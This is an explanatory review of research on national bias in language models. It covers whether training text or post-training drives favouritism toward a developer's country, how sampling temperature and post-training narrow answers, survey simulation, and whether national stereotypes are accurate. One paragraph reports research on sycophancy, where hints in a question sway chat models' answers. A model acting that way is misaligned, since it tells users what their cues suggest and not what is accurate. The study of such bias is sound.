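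"The maker's side" is also a loose description of the Western models' shift, because it means only that they moved against China. France's Mistral didn't favour France when asked in English. Its chat model scored −1.46 on France in English and +0.45 when the scenarios were in French. These figures are shaky, because in English the model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 9%.

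The question format may also be a poor test of base models. Most of the base models in the experiment gave nearly all their probability to the two permitted answers, but a model can do that while using little of what it has learned about the countries to choose between them. Post-training teaches a model to answer questions, so it could reveal a preference that was already there. Bladon and Bent say they can't rule this out, but they think the Qwen contrast points towards a new preference, at least in that family.

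The preference can also depend on whether the model explains its reasoning before choosing. When Bladon and Bent let the chat models do so, Qwen's score fell from +2.91 to +0.84, and its final choices were split almost evenly for and against China. The score of Google's Gemma moved further from zero, from −1.01 to −4.65. A forced choice without reasoning is therefore weak evidence of how strongly a model would lean in a full answer to a user.

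All the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They are far smaller than the models behind the most popular chatbots. The scenarios also left out the topics on which Chinese developers have the most reason to intervene, such as Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, because scenarios about them would not read the same with the countries reversed. Leaving these topics out may well have made the effect of post-training look smaller than it is.

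*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) notes that Alibaba used earlier Qwen chat models to filter Qwen 2.5's pre-training text and to write part of it. The base model therefore doesn't show what a model would learn from web text alone. If the earlier models happened to remove one-sided political text, the base model would look neutral because of that filtering rather than because of what is on the Chinese internet.

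### Do models share their makers' views?

Developers choose both the training text and the post-training, although Bladon and Bent's title contrasts humans with data. A model could resemble its maker through either the text or the post-training. The broadest comparison of this resemblance is *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, using up to six languages. They first requested only a description, much as an ordinary user might. In a new conversation, the same model then rated how positively that description portrayed the person.

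The ratings differed by the language of the request and by the region of the developer. Buyl and colleagues compared American models prompted in English with Chinese models prompted in Chinese. The people the American models portrayed much more favourably were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Those the Chinese models portrayed much more favourably were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

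That comparison changes the language and the developer together, so it can't show which matters. Buyl and colleagues' comparisons of models from the same country are more useful. Among American models asked in English, Google's Gemini was more favourable than the rest to people associated with progressive values, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty. Among Chinese models asked in Chinese, Baidu's leaned more towards China and Russia than Alibaba's did. Neither the language of the request nor the company's home country can explain these differences.

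Decisions within each company are the likely cause, but these include which pages to collect as well as how to rate answers. Buyl and colleagues say that they did not aim to identify causes, since most developers disclose too little. The ratings are also ambiguous. If Baidu's model rates its own description of a Chinese leader as positive, the description may be favorable, or the model may rate descriptions generously. How a model describes a politician also only partly reflects how it describes the politician's country.

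Waight and colleagues' own data show that the developer matters. When they compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o in the same language, DeepSeek's answer was more favourable to China on 99% of prompts, in both Chinese and English. GPT-4o also judged which answer was more favourable, but a gap that wide is unlikely to come from the judge alone. DeepSeek's models have also given survey answers closer to Americans' than to Chinese people's, so a model can favour one country's government even when its values are closer to those of people in another.

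Models don't resemble their makers in every task. Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026), in *We're Cooked!*, asked eight recent models to translate recipes into the language of "the enemy", "the aggressor", "the coloniser" or "the neighbour", without naming the language. None defaulted to its own developer's language. Apart from English, they chose Russian most often, whoever had built them. All eight chose Russian when the request was in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian or Azerbaijani. When GPT-5 did switch languages, its choices were closer to those of the Chinese models than to those of the American ones. Similar training text would explain this agreement, but so would the countries' shared history. Gorovaia and colleagues say they can't attribute it to any one factor.

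### Why both accounts can be right

In the Llama experiment, Waight and colleagues changed the training text and kept the post-training the same. Bladon and Bent kept the pre-training text the same and compared models before and after post-training. Each design can show that the stage it varied matters, but can't rule out an effect from the other stage.

It is even possible for each stage to account for the whole effect. The scores in this table are invented. They show how favourable four models might be to China, in log-odds, if post-training brought out a leaning that the text had planted:

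| | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced text | 0 | 0 |
| Text with much state media | 0 | +2 |

A researcher who compares the two finished models finds that the training text makes a difference of 2. Another, who follows the model in the bottom row through its training, finds that post-training makes a difference of 2. Both are right. Neither stage has any effect without the other, which statisticians call an interaction, so the difference can't be divided into a percentage from each stage.

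Some evidence suggests that base models carry leanings they rarely express. It comes from research on sycophancy, a different fault in which hints in a question sway a model's answer. Such hints swayed four of five base models only about 0.2% to 4% as often as their chat versions. Even so, the base models' internal activity showed a trace of the tendency, and post-training made that trace three to five times stronger. But the trace was clear only when the hint was an explicit suggestion from the user, so post-training seems to have created much of the behaviour.

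Bladon and Bent's figures provide weak evidence of the same kind about nations. When they switched the scenarios from English to Chinese, all seven base models became more favourable to China, by between 0.06 and 0.81. If the models were independent, all seven would move in the same direction by chance about one time in 64, but they are not entirely independent because they learned from overlapping text. Waight and colleagues' account predicts this shift, which appears before post-training. But an AI model had translated the scenarios in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency. Base models continue text in the style in which it starts, so the style of the translation could have caused the shift.

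Stereotypes seem to form mostly during pre-training. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 saved versions of open models. They measured which of two sentences a model assigns a higher probability, such as one saying Italy is full of lazy people and one saying it is full of diligent people. The test works equally well on base and chat models because it doesn't require them to answer a question. In a small version of OLMo 2, the preference for stereotypes rose mainly in the first 7% of pre-training, and post-training changed it only slightly. The models also tended to prefer a stereotype more strongly when its words appeared together more often in their training text.

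These results cover many kinds of stereotype, including race and gender, and come from models with at most 13 billion parameters, but they still seriously weaken any general claim that bias comes from post-training. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found similar evidence for politics. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every training collection it examined, and the imbalance correlated strongly with the political positions of the chat models and of most base models.

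A model may therefore learn early that certain words go with Italy, because pre-training consists of little besides learning which words follow which. It may learn later how to decide whose aircraft was in the wrong, because base models seldom have reason to make such a judgement and developers train chat models extensively in making judgements. On present evidence, the training text is the likelier source of national stereotypes. Post-training can strongly affect which country a model sides with, as Qwen shows, but "It's the humans, not the data" goes well beyond what seven pairs of small models can support.

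### The experiment that would separate them

To separate the two causes, researchers would need to start from the same base model and vary the text and the post-training independently. They could continue pre-training one copy on scripted Chinese news and another on ordinary Chinese web pages. They could then post-train each copy in two separate ways, for instance one modelled on Alibaba's methods and one on Meta's, to produce four models. If either the text or the post-training is the main cause, models that share it should give similar answers. If only the combination of scripted news and Alibaba's methods produces a strong preference for China, the causes interact.

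*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) used this kind of design to test for 32 cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists study in people. The researchers trained each of two base models on both its own example answers and those made for the other model. They concluded that the biases come from pretraining and that later training shifts them. Nobody appears to have done the same for views of nations.

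In an additional test, Waight and colleagues translated the post-training examples for Llama into Chinese, and the effect of the scripted news became weaker. Changing the language of the examples, but not their content, therefore altered how much the state media's influence showed in the answers. But they didn't vary what the examples teach about China or about political judgement, which Bladon and Bent's account depends on.

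A full version of the experiment would need more than one model for each combination, because with only one, researchers could mistake chance for an effect. Yahia and colleagues compared ten models that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. The overall preference for stereotypes varied by 3.94 percentage points, but the preference for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44 points. The experiment would also need a measure that works before and after post-training, such as comparing sentence probabilities, as well as full answers to questions that people really ask. It should include Taiwan and the other topics that Bladon and Bent had to leave out.

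Training large models from scratch on different mixtures of text would be the cleanest method, but it is too expensive for most researchers. Small models are affordable, and Yahia and colleagues used 25 that others had already trained on different mixtures. The results suggest that rebalancing the text will not be a simple fix, because one mixture of two collections produced a stronger preference for stereotypes (63.5% of sentence pairs) than either collection did alone (61.0% and 61.9%).

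Comparing saved versions from different points in post-training would then show whether the example answers or the later ratings cause the change. Bladon and Bent call this the obvious next step, and it is already possible with OLMo. For Qwen or ChatGPT, only the developers have the material to do it.

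## What counts as amplification, and how is it measured?

A language model amplifies a skew in its training text if its answers are more skewed than the text. If they are equally skewed, the model only reflects it. Whether a set of answers counts as amplification can depend on the baseline they are compared with.

Suppose 60% of the web pages about Nigerian politics in a model's training data centre on corruption. In a poll asking what foreigners should know about their country's politics, 45% of Nigerians say corruption. Of 100 journalists asked to write a four-paragraph introduction to the subject, 50 build it around corruption. If the model builds 60% of its introductions around corruption, it matches its training data but amplifies the view relative to both Nigerians and journalists. These figures are invented, and nobody appears to have measured all three baselines for any country.

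Comparing a model's output with its training text shows what training and sampling have added. Comparing it with a survey shows whether it misrepresents the people it describes, and comparing it with what human writers produce for the same task shows what changes for readers when a model writes the text instead of a person.

### What researchers have compared the output with

The most direct way to tell whether a model mirrors or amplifies its training text is to compare its output with that text. Few researchers can do this, because they need a model whose training text is public and searchable. Some use one model's training text to study another model. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) counted how often named entities occur in Dolma, the public collection used to train the early OLMo models. It then used the same counts to study Llama and Qwen, although nobody outside the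 companies that built those models knows how much their training text overlaps with Dolma.

In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) compared a model's output with its pretraining data. They had the base model OLMo-7B complete sentences about what a neighbour of a given nationality probably eats for dinner or is wearing, 300 times per topic for each of 110 cultures. Then they searched Dolma, the model's pretraining corpus, for documents that mention both the item and the nationality in a relevant context. They classed an item as memorised for a culture if its link with that culture stood out statistically from its links with the others.

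By this test, the model had memorised 46% of the food items and 26% of the clothing. Many of the rest were items such as chicken or jeans, which it named for at least half of all cultures. It also described Koreans as wearing kimonos, a garment it had memorised for Japan. Items that were extremely common in Dolma appeared regardless of nationality, and some cultures that Dolma seldom mentions had no memorised items.

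This shows where an item comes from, not that the model overuses it. To measure amplification, researchers would have to compare how often miso soup appears in the model's Japanese dinners with how often it appears in the Japanese dinners described in Dolma. They could do that for soup, but it would be much harder for a view such as "Nigerians are enterprising", which people can express in thousands of ways.

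Most comparisons with human writers use essays and stories that aren't about nations. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which help from a model raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike. In another, people who wrote essays with InstructGPT, an early chat model, produced less varied content. Both experiments compared people who had a model's help with people who didn't, so neither shows what a model would write alone. The comparison of GPT-2's stories with newspaper articles did concern nationalities, but the journalists hadn't been given the same task as the model.

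Most of the evidence therefore uses surveys. They measure what people think about religion or trust, and only occasionally what they think of a country, but they have large samples and provide exact percentages.

### What sampling does on its own

Lowering the temperature alone can turn reflection into amplification. In the example of crime and music in Nigeria, a view with a probability of 60% appeared 69% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and every time at 0. With only two views, a temperature of *T* raises the odds to the power 1/*T*, so odds of 1.5 to 1 become 1.5², or 2.25 to 1, at a temperature of 0.5. At 0.2, they become 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, and the view appears 88% of the time.

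The table shows what happens to the less likely of two views.

| Probability of the minority view | *T* = 1 | *T* = 0.7 | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 0.2 | *T* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 36% | 31% | 12% | 0% |
| 25% | 25% | 17% | 10% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 4% | 1.2% | 0.002% | 0% |

Lowering a model's temperature reduces the least common views proportionally the most. When there are two competing views, a temperature of 0.5 cuts a view with a 40% probability by less than a quarter, but cuts one with a 10% probability by almost nine-tenths. If a thousand journalists split 900 to 100, some readers would still see the minority view, whereas a model at a temperature of 0 would give every reader the majority view.

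Real models apply temperature to tokens rather than to whole views, so the wording matters too. Suppose the 60% view has three equally likely wordings, at 20% each, and the 40% view has only one. At a temperature of 0, the model always writes the 40% view, because its wording is the most likely. Even at 0.5, the 40% view appears 57% of the time. Low temperatures therefore amplify the most common *wording*, which may not express the most common view. This should favour text that many pages repeat word for word, such as scripted government news, over opinions that everyone phrases differently.

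### What post-training does to the range of answers

Post-training can have the same effect as a low temperature, but users can't switch it off. One cause is human raters' preference for typical answers. When two replies are equally correct, raters tend to choose the one to which a base model assigns a higher probability, according to research cited in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. Collecting more ratings doesn't remove this preference.

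Even a mild preference for typical replies can amplify a dominant view. Developers usually reward replies that raters like and penalise the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour. The best solution to this trade-off gives each reply a probability proportional to *p* × exp(*r*/*β*), where *p* is its earlier probability, *r* is the reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty. If the reward includes a bonus for typical replies equal to *α* log *p*, the new probability is proportional to *p*^(1 + *α*/*β*). When *α* equals *β*, the exponent is 2, the same as sampling from the earlier model at a temperature of 0.5. A view with a 60% probability then rises to 69%, even at a sampling temperature of 1.

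Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss of variety at each stage of post-training, using intermediate versions of the Olmo 3 language models. For each prompt, they generated 16 replies and calculated how much they differed in meaning, on a scale where 0 means they all mean the same thing. Averaged over 15 tasks, this difference fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for the version that reasons before answering and 0.11 for the one that answers directly. The 16 replies contained the equivalent of about 3.4 different answers before post-training and 1.8 after.

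The training data seems to matter as much as the method. The reasoning version lost 62% of its variety when it learned from example answers that all came from only two other models. The direct version learned from a wider range of examples and lost 38% at that stage, but it lost another 23% when it learned from pairs of better and worse replies. Versions that skipped both stages kept 93% of their variety on average.

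Users may not notice the loss, because the wording can become more varied while the content narrows. In creative writing, the reasoning version's vocabulary score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the distance in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who asks for a new version of a story would get much the same plot in different words.

On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, the reasoning version's replies lost 78% of their variety. They still contradicted one another quite often, and Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected a real range of positions or inconsistency.

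Some of the loss of variety was an improvement, because the models made fewer mistakes on tasks with checkable answers. When the researchers compared only correct answers, 38% of the reduction in variety remained on one set of programming problems, though 83% remained on a test of following instructions. An AI judge also preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. In descriptions of a country, however, mistakes are hard to separate from minority views.

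The Olmo 3 models in that study have 7 billion parameters, and the output of larger models may narrow more. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that post-trained models' output becomes less varied as the models grow, and that training them on more examples reduces the variety further. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that models can also give more varied answers than people do, depending on the model and the dataset.

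In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) found the same narrowing in answers about national populations. The study gave 11 models short descriptions of real respondents to the World Values Survey in 12 countries and had the models predict each person's answers to six questions. Ziaei then divided the standard deviation of the predictions within each country by that of the real answers. A ratio of 1 means the simulated people differ from one another as much as the real ones do.

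The base model, Llama 3.1 70B, had a ratio of 1.22, so its simulated people differed too much. After training on example answers, which turned it into the chat model Tulu 3, the ratio fell to 0.59, while accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. Later stages of post-training restored almost none of the spread. Other companies' chat models had similar ratios, including 0.60 for Claude Opus 4 and 0.65 for GPT-5.4-mini, though Gemini 2.5 Pro had a ratio of 0.87.

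The loss of spread also differed between countries. The base model exaggerated the spread equally in the five rich Western countries and the seven others, but after the first stage of post-training the ratio was 0.81 in the Western countries and 0.43 elsewhere. Training Tulu 3 further on survey answers made it more accurate but widened this gap. Its predictions then showed 87% of the real spread for Britain and 11% for Nigeria. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed fewer than 4% of this model's predictions, so low-temperature sampling alone does not explain the lost variety.

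### Majority answers where there is no majority

A model that always gives the most common answer does little harm when nearly everyone agrees. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how often people agree, using GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions that Durmus and colleagues assembled. In 56.8% of its 28,763 question-country pairs, no answer got more than 60% of responses, which Wu and colleagues describe as having no clear majority. An answer with 55% support would fall below this threshold, though it is a majority in the ordinary sense. Still, in all of these pairs, at least 40% of responses differed from the top answer.

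Wu and colleagues call it "majority-default collapse" when a model puts most of its probability on one answer although many people choose others. The 56.8% figure describes the surveys and shows only how often a collapse would matter. To test whether it happens, Wu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer for each country. On questions that divided people, the model put too much probability on one option and too little on the others. In one case, it concentrated on a single option even though the most popular answer had only 30% support.

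Part of this result may come from the temperature setting. Wu and colleagues calculated the probabilities at a temperature of 0.1, which raises odds to the tenth power, so a leaning of 60 to 40 would become about 98 to 2. The comparison is valid for a user who runs the model at that temperature, but it can't show how lopsided the model's probabilities were before that adjustment.

The most complete collapse in Ziaei's study came on a question about whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, with answers from 1 ("never") to 10 ("always"). The Tulu 3 model with the extra survey training answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents in the 11 countries where interviewers had asked the question. GPT-4o's answers had no spread either. Respondents' actual answers averaged 3.44 in Kenya and 2.23 in Nigeria, and varied widely in both countries. The models gave the morally right answer and the most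 common one, but they represented Kenyan opinion poorly. This kind of collapse can hide a minority's view, though here it also avoided the insult of attributing to individual Kenyans a view that most of them may reject.

The task encourages such answers. If 60% of a group agrees with a statement and the model knows nothing else about its members, predicting "agree" for everyone is right 60% of the time. Predicting "agree" for a random 60% of them reproduces the group's 60/40 split but is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). In Ziaei's data, a program that gave the most common answer to each question would have been right 52.6% of the time, almost exactly as often as GPT-4o.

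Ordinary statistical models also make predictions that vary less than people's real answers. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) predicted the answers of 340 Americans to two questions about vaccines. A standard statistical model that used six facts about each person produced 71% of the real variance on one question and 83% on the other. GPT-5.4-mini, given the same facts, produced about a quarter. Predictions can also vary too much. On vaccine safety, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 164% of the real variance because it predicted that 34% of people would deny that vaccines are safe, when only 4% did.

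For this reason, identical predictions aren't always a sign of amplification. Ziaei estimated that the best possible single guesses from these descriptions would keep about 31% of the real spread. The survey-trained model kept less than that for Nigeria (11%), Ethiopia (16%) and Kenya (25%), so the task can't account for the whole loss in those three countries.

Models can often describe a divided population much better than they can answer on its behalf. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) compared two ways of getting an opinion from a model. They asked it what percentage of a country's people would choose each option, and they also told it to answer as a typical member of that country and measured the probability it gave each option. On average, the two methods gave different most likely answers for 37% of World Values Survey questions.

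The results differed even more in spread, which Liu, Kaneko and Chu measured with entropy. Entropy rises as answers become more evenly divided. It was 0.77 for real people, 0.83 to 0.87 for the percentages the three models stated, and only 0.17 to 0.51 for the models' own choices. A model that can report that a country is divided will usually still answer as if its people nearly all agreed.

When Liu and colleagues ranked countries by their similarity to DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, they used percentages that the model stated, so the scores describe what the model can report about opinion, which may differ from the answers it would give. Using stated percentages also raises some countries' similarity scores. Mongolia ranked second of 66 for one OLMo model, even though the model's training data contained almost no Mongolian text, because Mongolians' answers are nearly evenly divided and the model's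 stated percentages tend to be even too.

### What a country's name adds

If a model mostly repeats one typical answer per country, its answers should depend heavily on the country's name and very little on anything else about the person. Wang (2026) tested this in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, using 42 questions from the European Social Survey. "Silicon sampling" means using a language model to stand in for survey respondents. Two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, answered the questions as 685 real respondents from each of 30 countries.

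For each question, Wang calculated the correlation between the simulated and real national averages. When Qwen had only each respondent's gender, age and birth year, the median correlation was −0.03, effectively zero. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52. The country's name alone produced the same median, and adding education, income or politics did not consistently improve it. When Wang gave respondents the wrong country, the simulated averages tracked those of their real countries less well than when the prompt named no country.

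Predictions for individuals were close to useless. Within countries, the median correlation between simulated and real answers was never above 0.028, whereas a simple statistical model given five facts about each person reached 0.210. Qwen's simulated respondents gave different answers, but when Wang repeated the simulation, 95% of the variance within countries was random variation between runs rather than an effect of traits such as age and income.

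Wang calls the name's effect a "country-level assumption". It could come from survey reports in the training text or from stereotypes, and the correlation doesn't show which. The assumption isn't especially accurate. Averaging the real results of a country's neighbours ranked the countries about as well (0.55) and estimated their actual averages with less than a third of the error.

The format of the questions distorted some of the results. Qwen ranked the countries in roughly reverse order on 11 of the 42 questions, including whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. On nearly all of these, a higher number meant less agreement, and the prompt gave only the range of numbers. When Wang labeled the two ends of the scale in words, most of the reversals disappeared. A researcher who saw only the first version might have concluded that the model was wrong about which countries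 are tolerant, when it had misread the scale.

These are small models, and others may do better. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) made a similar comparison across the 27 EU countries and found that some models preserved a meaningful part of the national differences, though how much depended on the model and the subject. It also warns that a model can put countries in roughly the right order and still get their averages wrong.

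### Do models shrink national differences or exaggerate them?

Two of the most relevant studies seem to contradict each other. Eriksson and colleagues found that four leading models understated the differences between societies' everyday norms. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found that models greatly overstate the influence of nationality and other group memberships. Chen and colleagues explicitly reject the idea that models flatten the differences between groups.

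Both studies could be right, because they measured different things. Eriksson and colleagues measured how far apart the national averages were. Across the four models, the standard deviation of these averages was between 43% and 49% of the real figure. Within each society, the models spread their ratings of different behaviours more widely than people did, so a general tendency to give middling numbers doesn't explain the result. Chen and colleagues measured eta-squared, the share of all the variation in answers that group membership explains. It depends on both the distance between groups and how much people within each group disagree.

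An invented example shows how the distance can shrink while the share grows. People in two nations of equal size answer a question on a scale from 1 to 10. The nations' true averages are 4 and 6, with a standard deviation of 2.5 within each. Each average is 1 point from the overall average of 5, so the variance between nations is 1² = 1. The variance within them is 2.5² = 6.25. Nationality therefore explains 1/(1 + 6.25), or about 14%, of the variance.

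A model simulates the same two nations and gives them averages of 4.5 and 5.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each. The gap between the averages is half its real size. The variance between the nations and the variance within them are both 0.5² = 0.25, so nationality explains 50% of the total variance. The simulation makes the nations look more alike than they are, but it also makes the members of each nation look almost interchangeable.

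For this to happen, the spread within nations must shrink by a larger factor than the spread between them. Eriksson and colleagues can't show whether it does, because they asked the models only for each society's average. Wang measured both. Given full descriptions of the respondents, Qwen kept 28% of the real spread between countries and about 60% of the spread within them. Nearly all the variation it produced within countries was noise, so the 60% figure doesn't necessarily contradict the explanation. The last two rows of the table apply Wang's ratios to the invented nations, first with the noise and then without it.

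| | Spread between nations (real = 1) | Spread within nations (real = 1) | Variance that nationality explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people in the example | 1 | 1 | 14% |
| Model in the example | 0.5 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Wang's ratios, all variation | 0.28 | 0.6 | 3% |
| Wang's ratios, without the noise | 0.28 | 0.13 | 41% |

Nationality explains less of the variation in Qwen's answers than in real people's when Qwen answers once for each person, but far more once the randomness in Qwen's answers is removed. The 41% figure is somewhat too high, because real people also answer inconsistently from one interview to the next, and the calculation removes this noise only from Qwen's answers. It is still the more relevant figure for stereotypes, because two simulated Finns whose answers differ only by chance are both being treated as generic Finns.

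Ziaei's results fit less well. At a temperature of 0, where there is almost no noise, most chat models still kept around 60% of the spread within countries. If such a model also kept 45% of the spread between countries, as the models did for everyday norms, nationality would explain about 8% of the variance in the example instead of the true 14%. This is only a rough check because it combines results from different questions and models. But Ziaei's descriptions told the models how traditional, trusting and religious each person was, so the models had more than nationality to go on. The simulated members of a nation seem to become interchangeable mainly when the prompt says little about their values, and most people who ask a chatbot about Nigerians don't describe any individual's values.

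Chen and colleagues' results for nationality are less reliable than they appear. They used about 91 World Values Survey respondents per question, from as many as 63 countries, so most countries had only one or two. With groups this small, eta-squared is high even for random answers. If 91 people from 63 countries answered at random, nationality would "explain" 62/90, or 69%, of the variance on average. The researchers calculated the figures for real people from the full survey of more than 90,000 respondents, which is large enough to make this effect very small. Unless they pooled or excluded the smallest groups, part of the exaggeration they found comes from the sample.

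The same problem affects the finding that most directly contradicts Eriksson and colleagues. Chen and colleagues report that models typically made the gaps between groups two to nearly five times as large as they are on the World Values Survey. To calculate a gap, they took the share of people in each group at the top end of the scale and subtracted the lowest share from the highest. In a country with one respondent, that share can only be 0% or 100%, so among dozens of such countries a gap of 100 points is almost guaranteed. Their figures also cover other groupings, such as education.

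Their American results are much harder to dismiss, because there were only seven political groups for about 100 respondents. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' actual confidence in banks, but they explained up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. Models can clearly exaggerate how much a group label matters, but the evidence that they do so for nationality comes mainly from Wang's repeated simulations.

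The evidence that models understate differences between nations is broader. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) found this pattern in predictions of life satisfaction. After accounting for income, health and similar factors, the effect of living in a particular country ranged from −2.1 to +1.0 points among real people, but mostly from −0.5 to +0.5 in the models' predictions, even though the prompts named the country. DeepSeek-R1's scores for six countries were very similar, and Liu and colleagues concluded that its answers reflect something like an average view, with little sensitivity to any one country.

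There are exceptions on individual questions. When Durmus and colleagues asked their model to answer as a Russian, it disapproved of sex outside marriage, exaggerating a difference that hardly exists. Averages over 150 everyday scenarios can hide a few such cases, and a single case is enough for a stereotype. Researchers could look for these cases by using Wang's design, with hundreds of respondents per country and repeated runs, on a current model. For each question, they could then report separately how far apart the nations are, how much people within each nation differ, and how much of that difference is noise.

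## When is a generalisation about a nation a stereotype, and is it false?

A belief that attributes a trait to people because of their nationality is a stereotype whether it is true or false, flattering or insulting. Some psychologists have defined stereotypes as inaccurate. Gordon Allport's *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), for example, defined a stereotype as an "exaggerated belief" about a category. Lee Jussim, a social psychologist at Rutgers University, objects to this in *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, a post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. He argues that researchers would then have to prove a belief false before calling it a stereotype, which they have seldom done. Leaving truth out of the definition also lets researchers ask how often national stereotypes are false.

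The definition applies to a language model's text if the text attributes a trait to people because of their nationality, whether or not the model holds beliefs.

### Averages, generic sentences, judgements and rankings

Several kinds of sentence look like stereotypes, and each needs a different check.

| Sentence | What it is | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| "On average, Dutch people cycle further than Belgians." | An average | Compare travel surveys |
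| "The Dutch cycle." | A generic sentence | First find out what readers take it to mean |
| "Dutch cycling culture is admirable." | A value judgement | Facts can support it but can't settle it |
| "The Netherlands is the top country for cycling." | A ranking | Choose a measure, then compare countries |
| "Pieter is Dutch, so he'll come by bike." | A stereotype applied to a person | Ask Pieter |

A ranking doesn't show how large the differences between countries are. A country where 30.1% of people cycle to work ranks above one where 30.0% do, though no visitor could notice the difference. Value judgements are harder to spot, because many words for traits also express approval or disapproval. "Germans are reliable" and "Germans are rigid" may describe the same habit of keeping to a plan.

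Generic sentences are the hardest to judge because they don't say how many people they describe. The psychologists Bian and Cimpian argue that most stereotypes take this form and are therefore inaccurate. People accept that "mosquitos carry the West Nile virus", although few mosquitos do, so they might accept a claim about a nation on equally thin evidence. Jussim replies that Bian and Cimpian offer no data on how many stereotypes are generic or on what people mean by them. He would agree that "Alaska is cold" while knowing that Juneau often reaches 70°F (21°C). His example suggests that a generic sentence can be true despite exceptions, but it doesn't show that all such sentences are true. If a model writes "the Dutch cycle", some readers may correctly understand that the Dutch cycle more than most nations, while others may wrongly conclude that nearly all of them do.

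### Three hard cases

Suppose 60% of Dutch adults cycle every week (an invented figure). A user asks a model how Pieter, a new colleague from Utrecht, probably gets around, and the model answers "by bike". The model has applied a true average to one person because he is Dutch, so its answer is a stereotype. It's also a sensible guess, and would be right 60% of the time. It would be a mistake if the model stated it as fact or repeated it after the user mentioned Pieter's bad knee. According to Jussim, people usually avoid the second mistake, since stereotypes have little or no effect on their judgements once they have clear, relevant information about an individual.

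Suppose a model writes 100 stories about Dutch characters, and all 100 characters cycle every week. Cycling is harmless, and no single story contains a false statement. Together, though, the stories imply that every Dutch adult cycles weekly, when 40% don't. Someone who reads only one story can't detect this stereotype. A researcher could test whether nationality is the cause by changing only "Dutch" to "Portuguese" in the request. If the Portuguese characters don't cycle, the model added the cycling because the earlier characters were Dutch.

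Flattering traits count too, because the definition doesn't depend on whether a trait is good or bad. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, give the example "Asians are good at math". Researchers who look only for negative words would miss such cases, and praise can be as inaccurate as insults. People think the inhabitants of rich countries are more conscientious than those of poor ones, although personality measurements show no such difference, according to Hřebíčková, Mõttus and colleagues (2018), in *How accurate are national stereotypes?*

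### Beliefs about national character against measured personality

The best-known test of national stereotypes is *National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures* (Terracciano, Abdel-Khalek and colleagues, *Science*, 2005). The researchers asked 3,989 people, mostly students, to describe the typical member of their own culture on 30 scales, such as anxious to calm. Most of the cultures were nations, but a few were regions such as Northern Ireland. The researchers then compared the answers with personality measurements of real people, including 11,479 descriptions by someone who knew the person well, from 47 of the cultures, and 25,732 self-descriptions, from 30.

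Individual students agreed only modestly about their compatriots, but the average for each culture was very stable. These averages were almost unrelated to the measurements. The researchers correlated beliefs with measurements across cultures, trait by trait, and the median of the 70 correlations was 0.04. Only 11 were statistically significant, and five of those were negative, meaning that students in cultures with more of the trait tended to believe their compatriots had less of it.

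Canada and the United States show how inaccurate national stereotypes can be. The measured personality profiles of Canadians and Americans were similar, with a correlation of 0.66. But Canadians' descriptions of a typical Canadian and Americans' descriptions of a typical American were negatively correlated (−0.53).

The beliefs also made nations look much further apart than the measurements did. On a scale with a standard deviation of 10, German-speaking Swiss students rated their typical compatriot 28 points higher on conscientiousness than Indonesian students rated theirs. The measured difference was about 4 points, and no two cultures' measured scores differed by more than 8. This comparison is rough, because the researchers standardised the two questionnaires separately. But in *Personality traits across countries*, Kajonius and Mac Giolla (2017) also found only small personality differences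 between 22 countries, using data from 130,602 people.

Personal experience doesn't seem to be the source of these beliefs. Terracciano and colleagues also asked the students outside the United States to describe a typical American, and those who had been there gave nearly the same description as those who hadn't (a correlation of 0.91). Two of the researchers, McCrae and Terracciano, later wrote that national stereotypes are "not even exaggerations of real differences: They are fictions" (quoted in the Association for Psychological Science article *Research on National Character Dispels Personality Stereotypes*).

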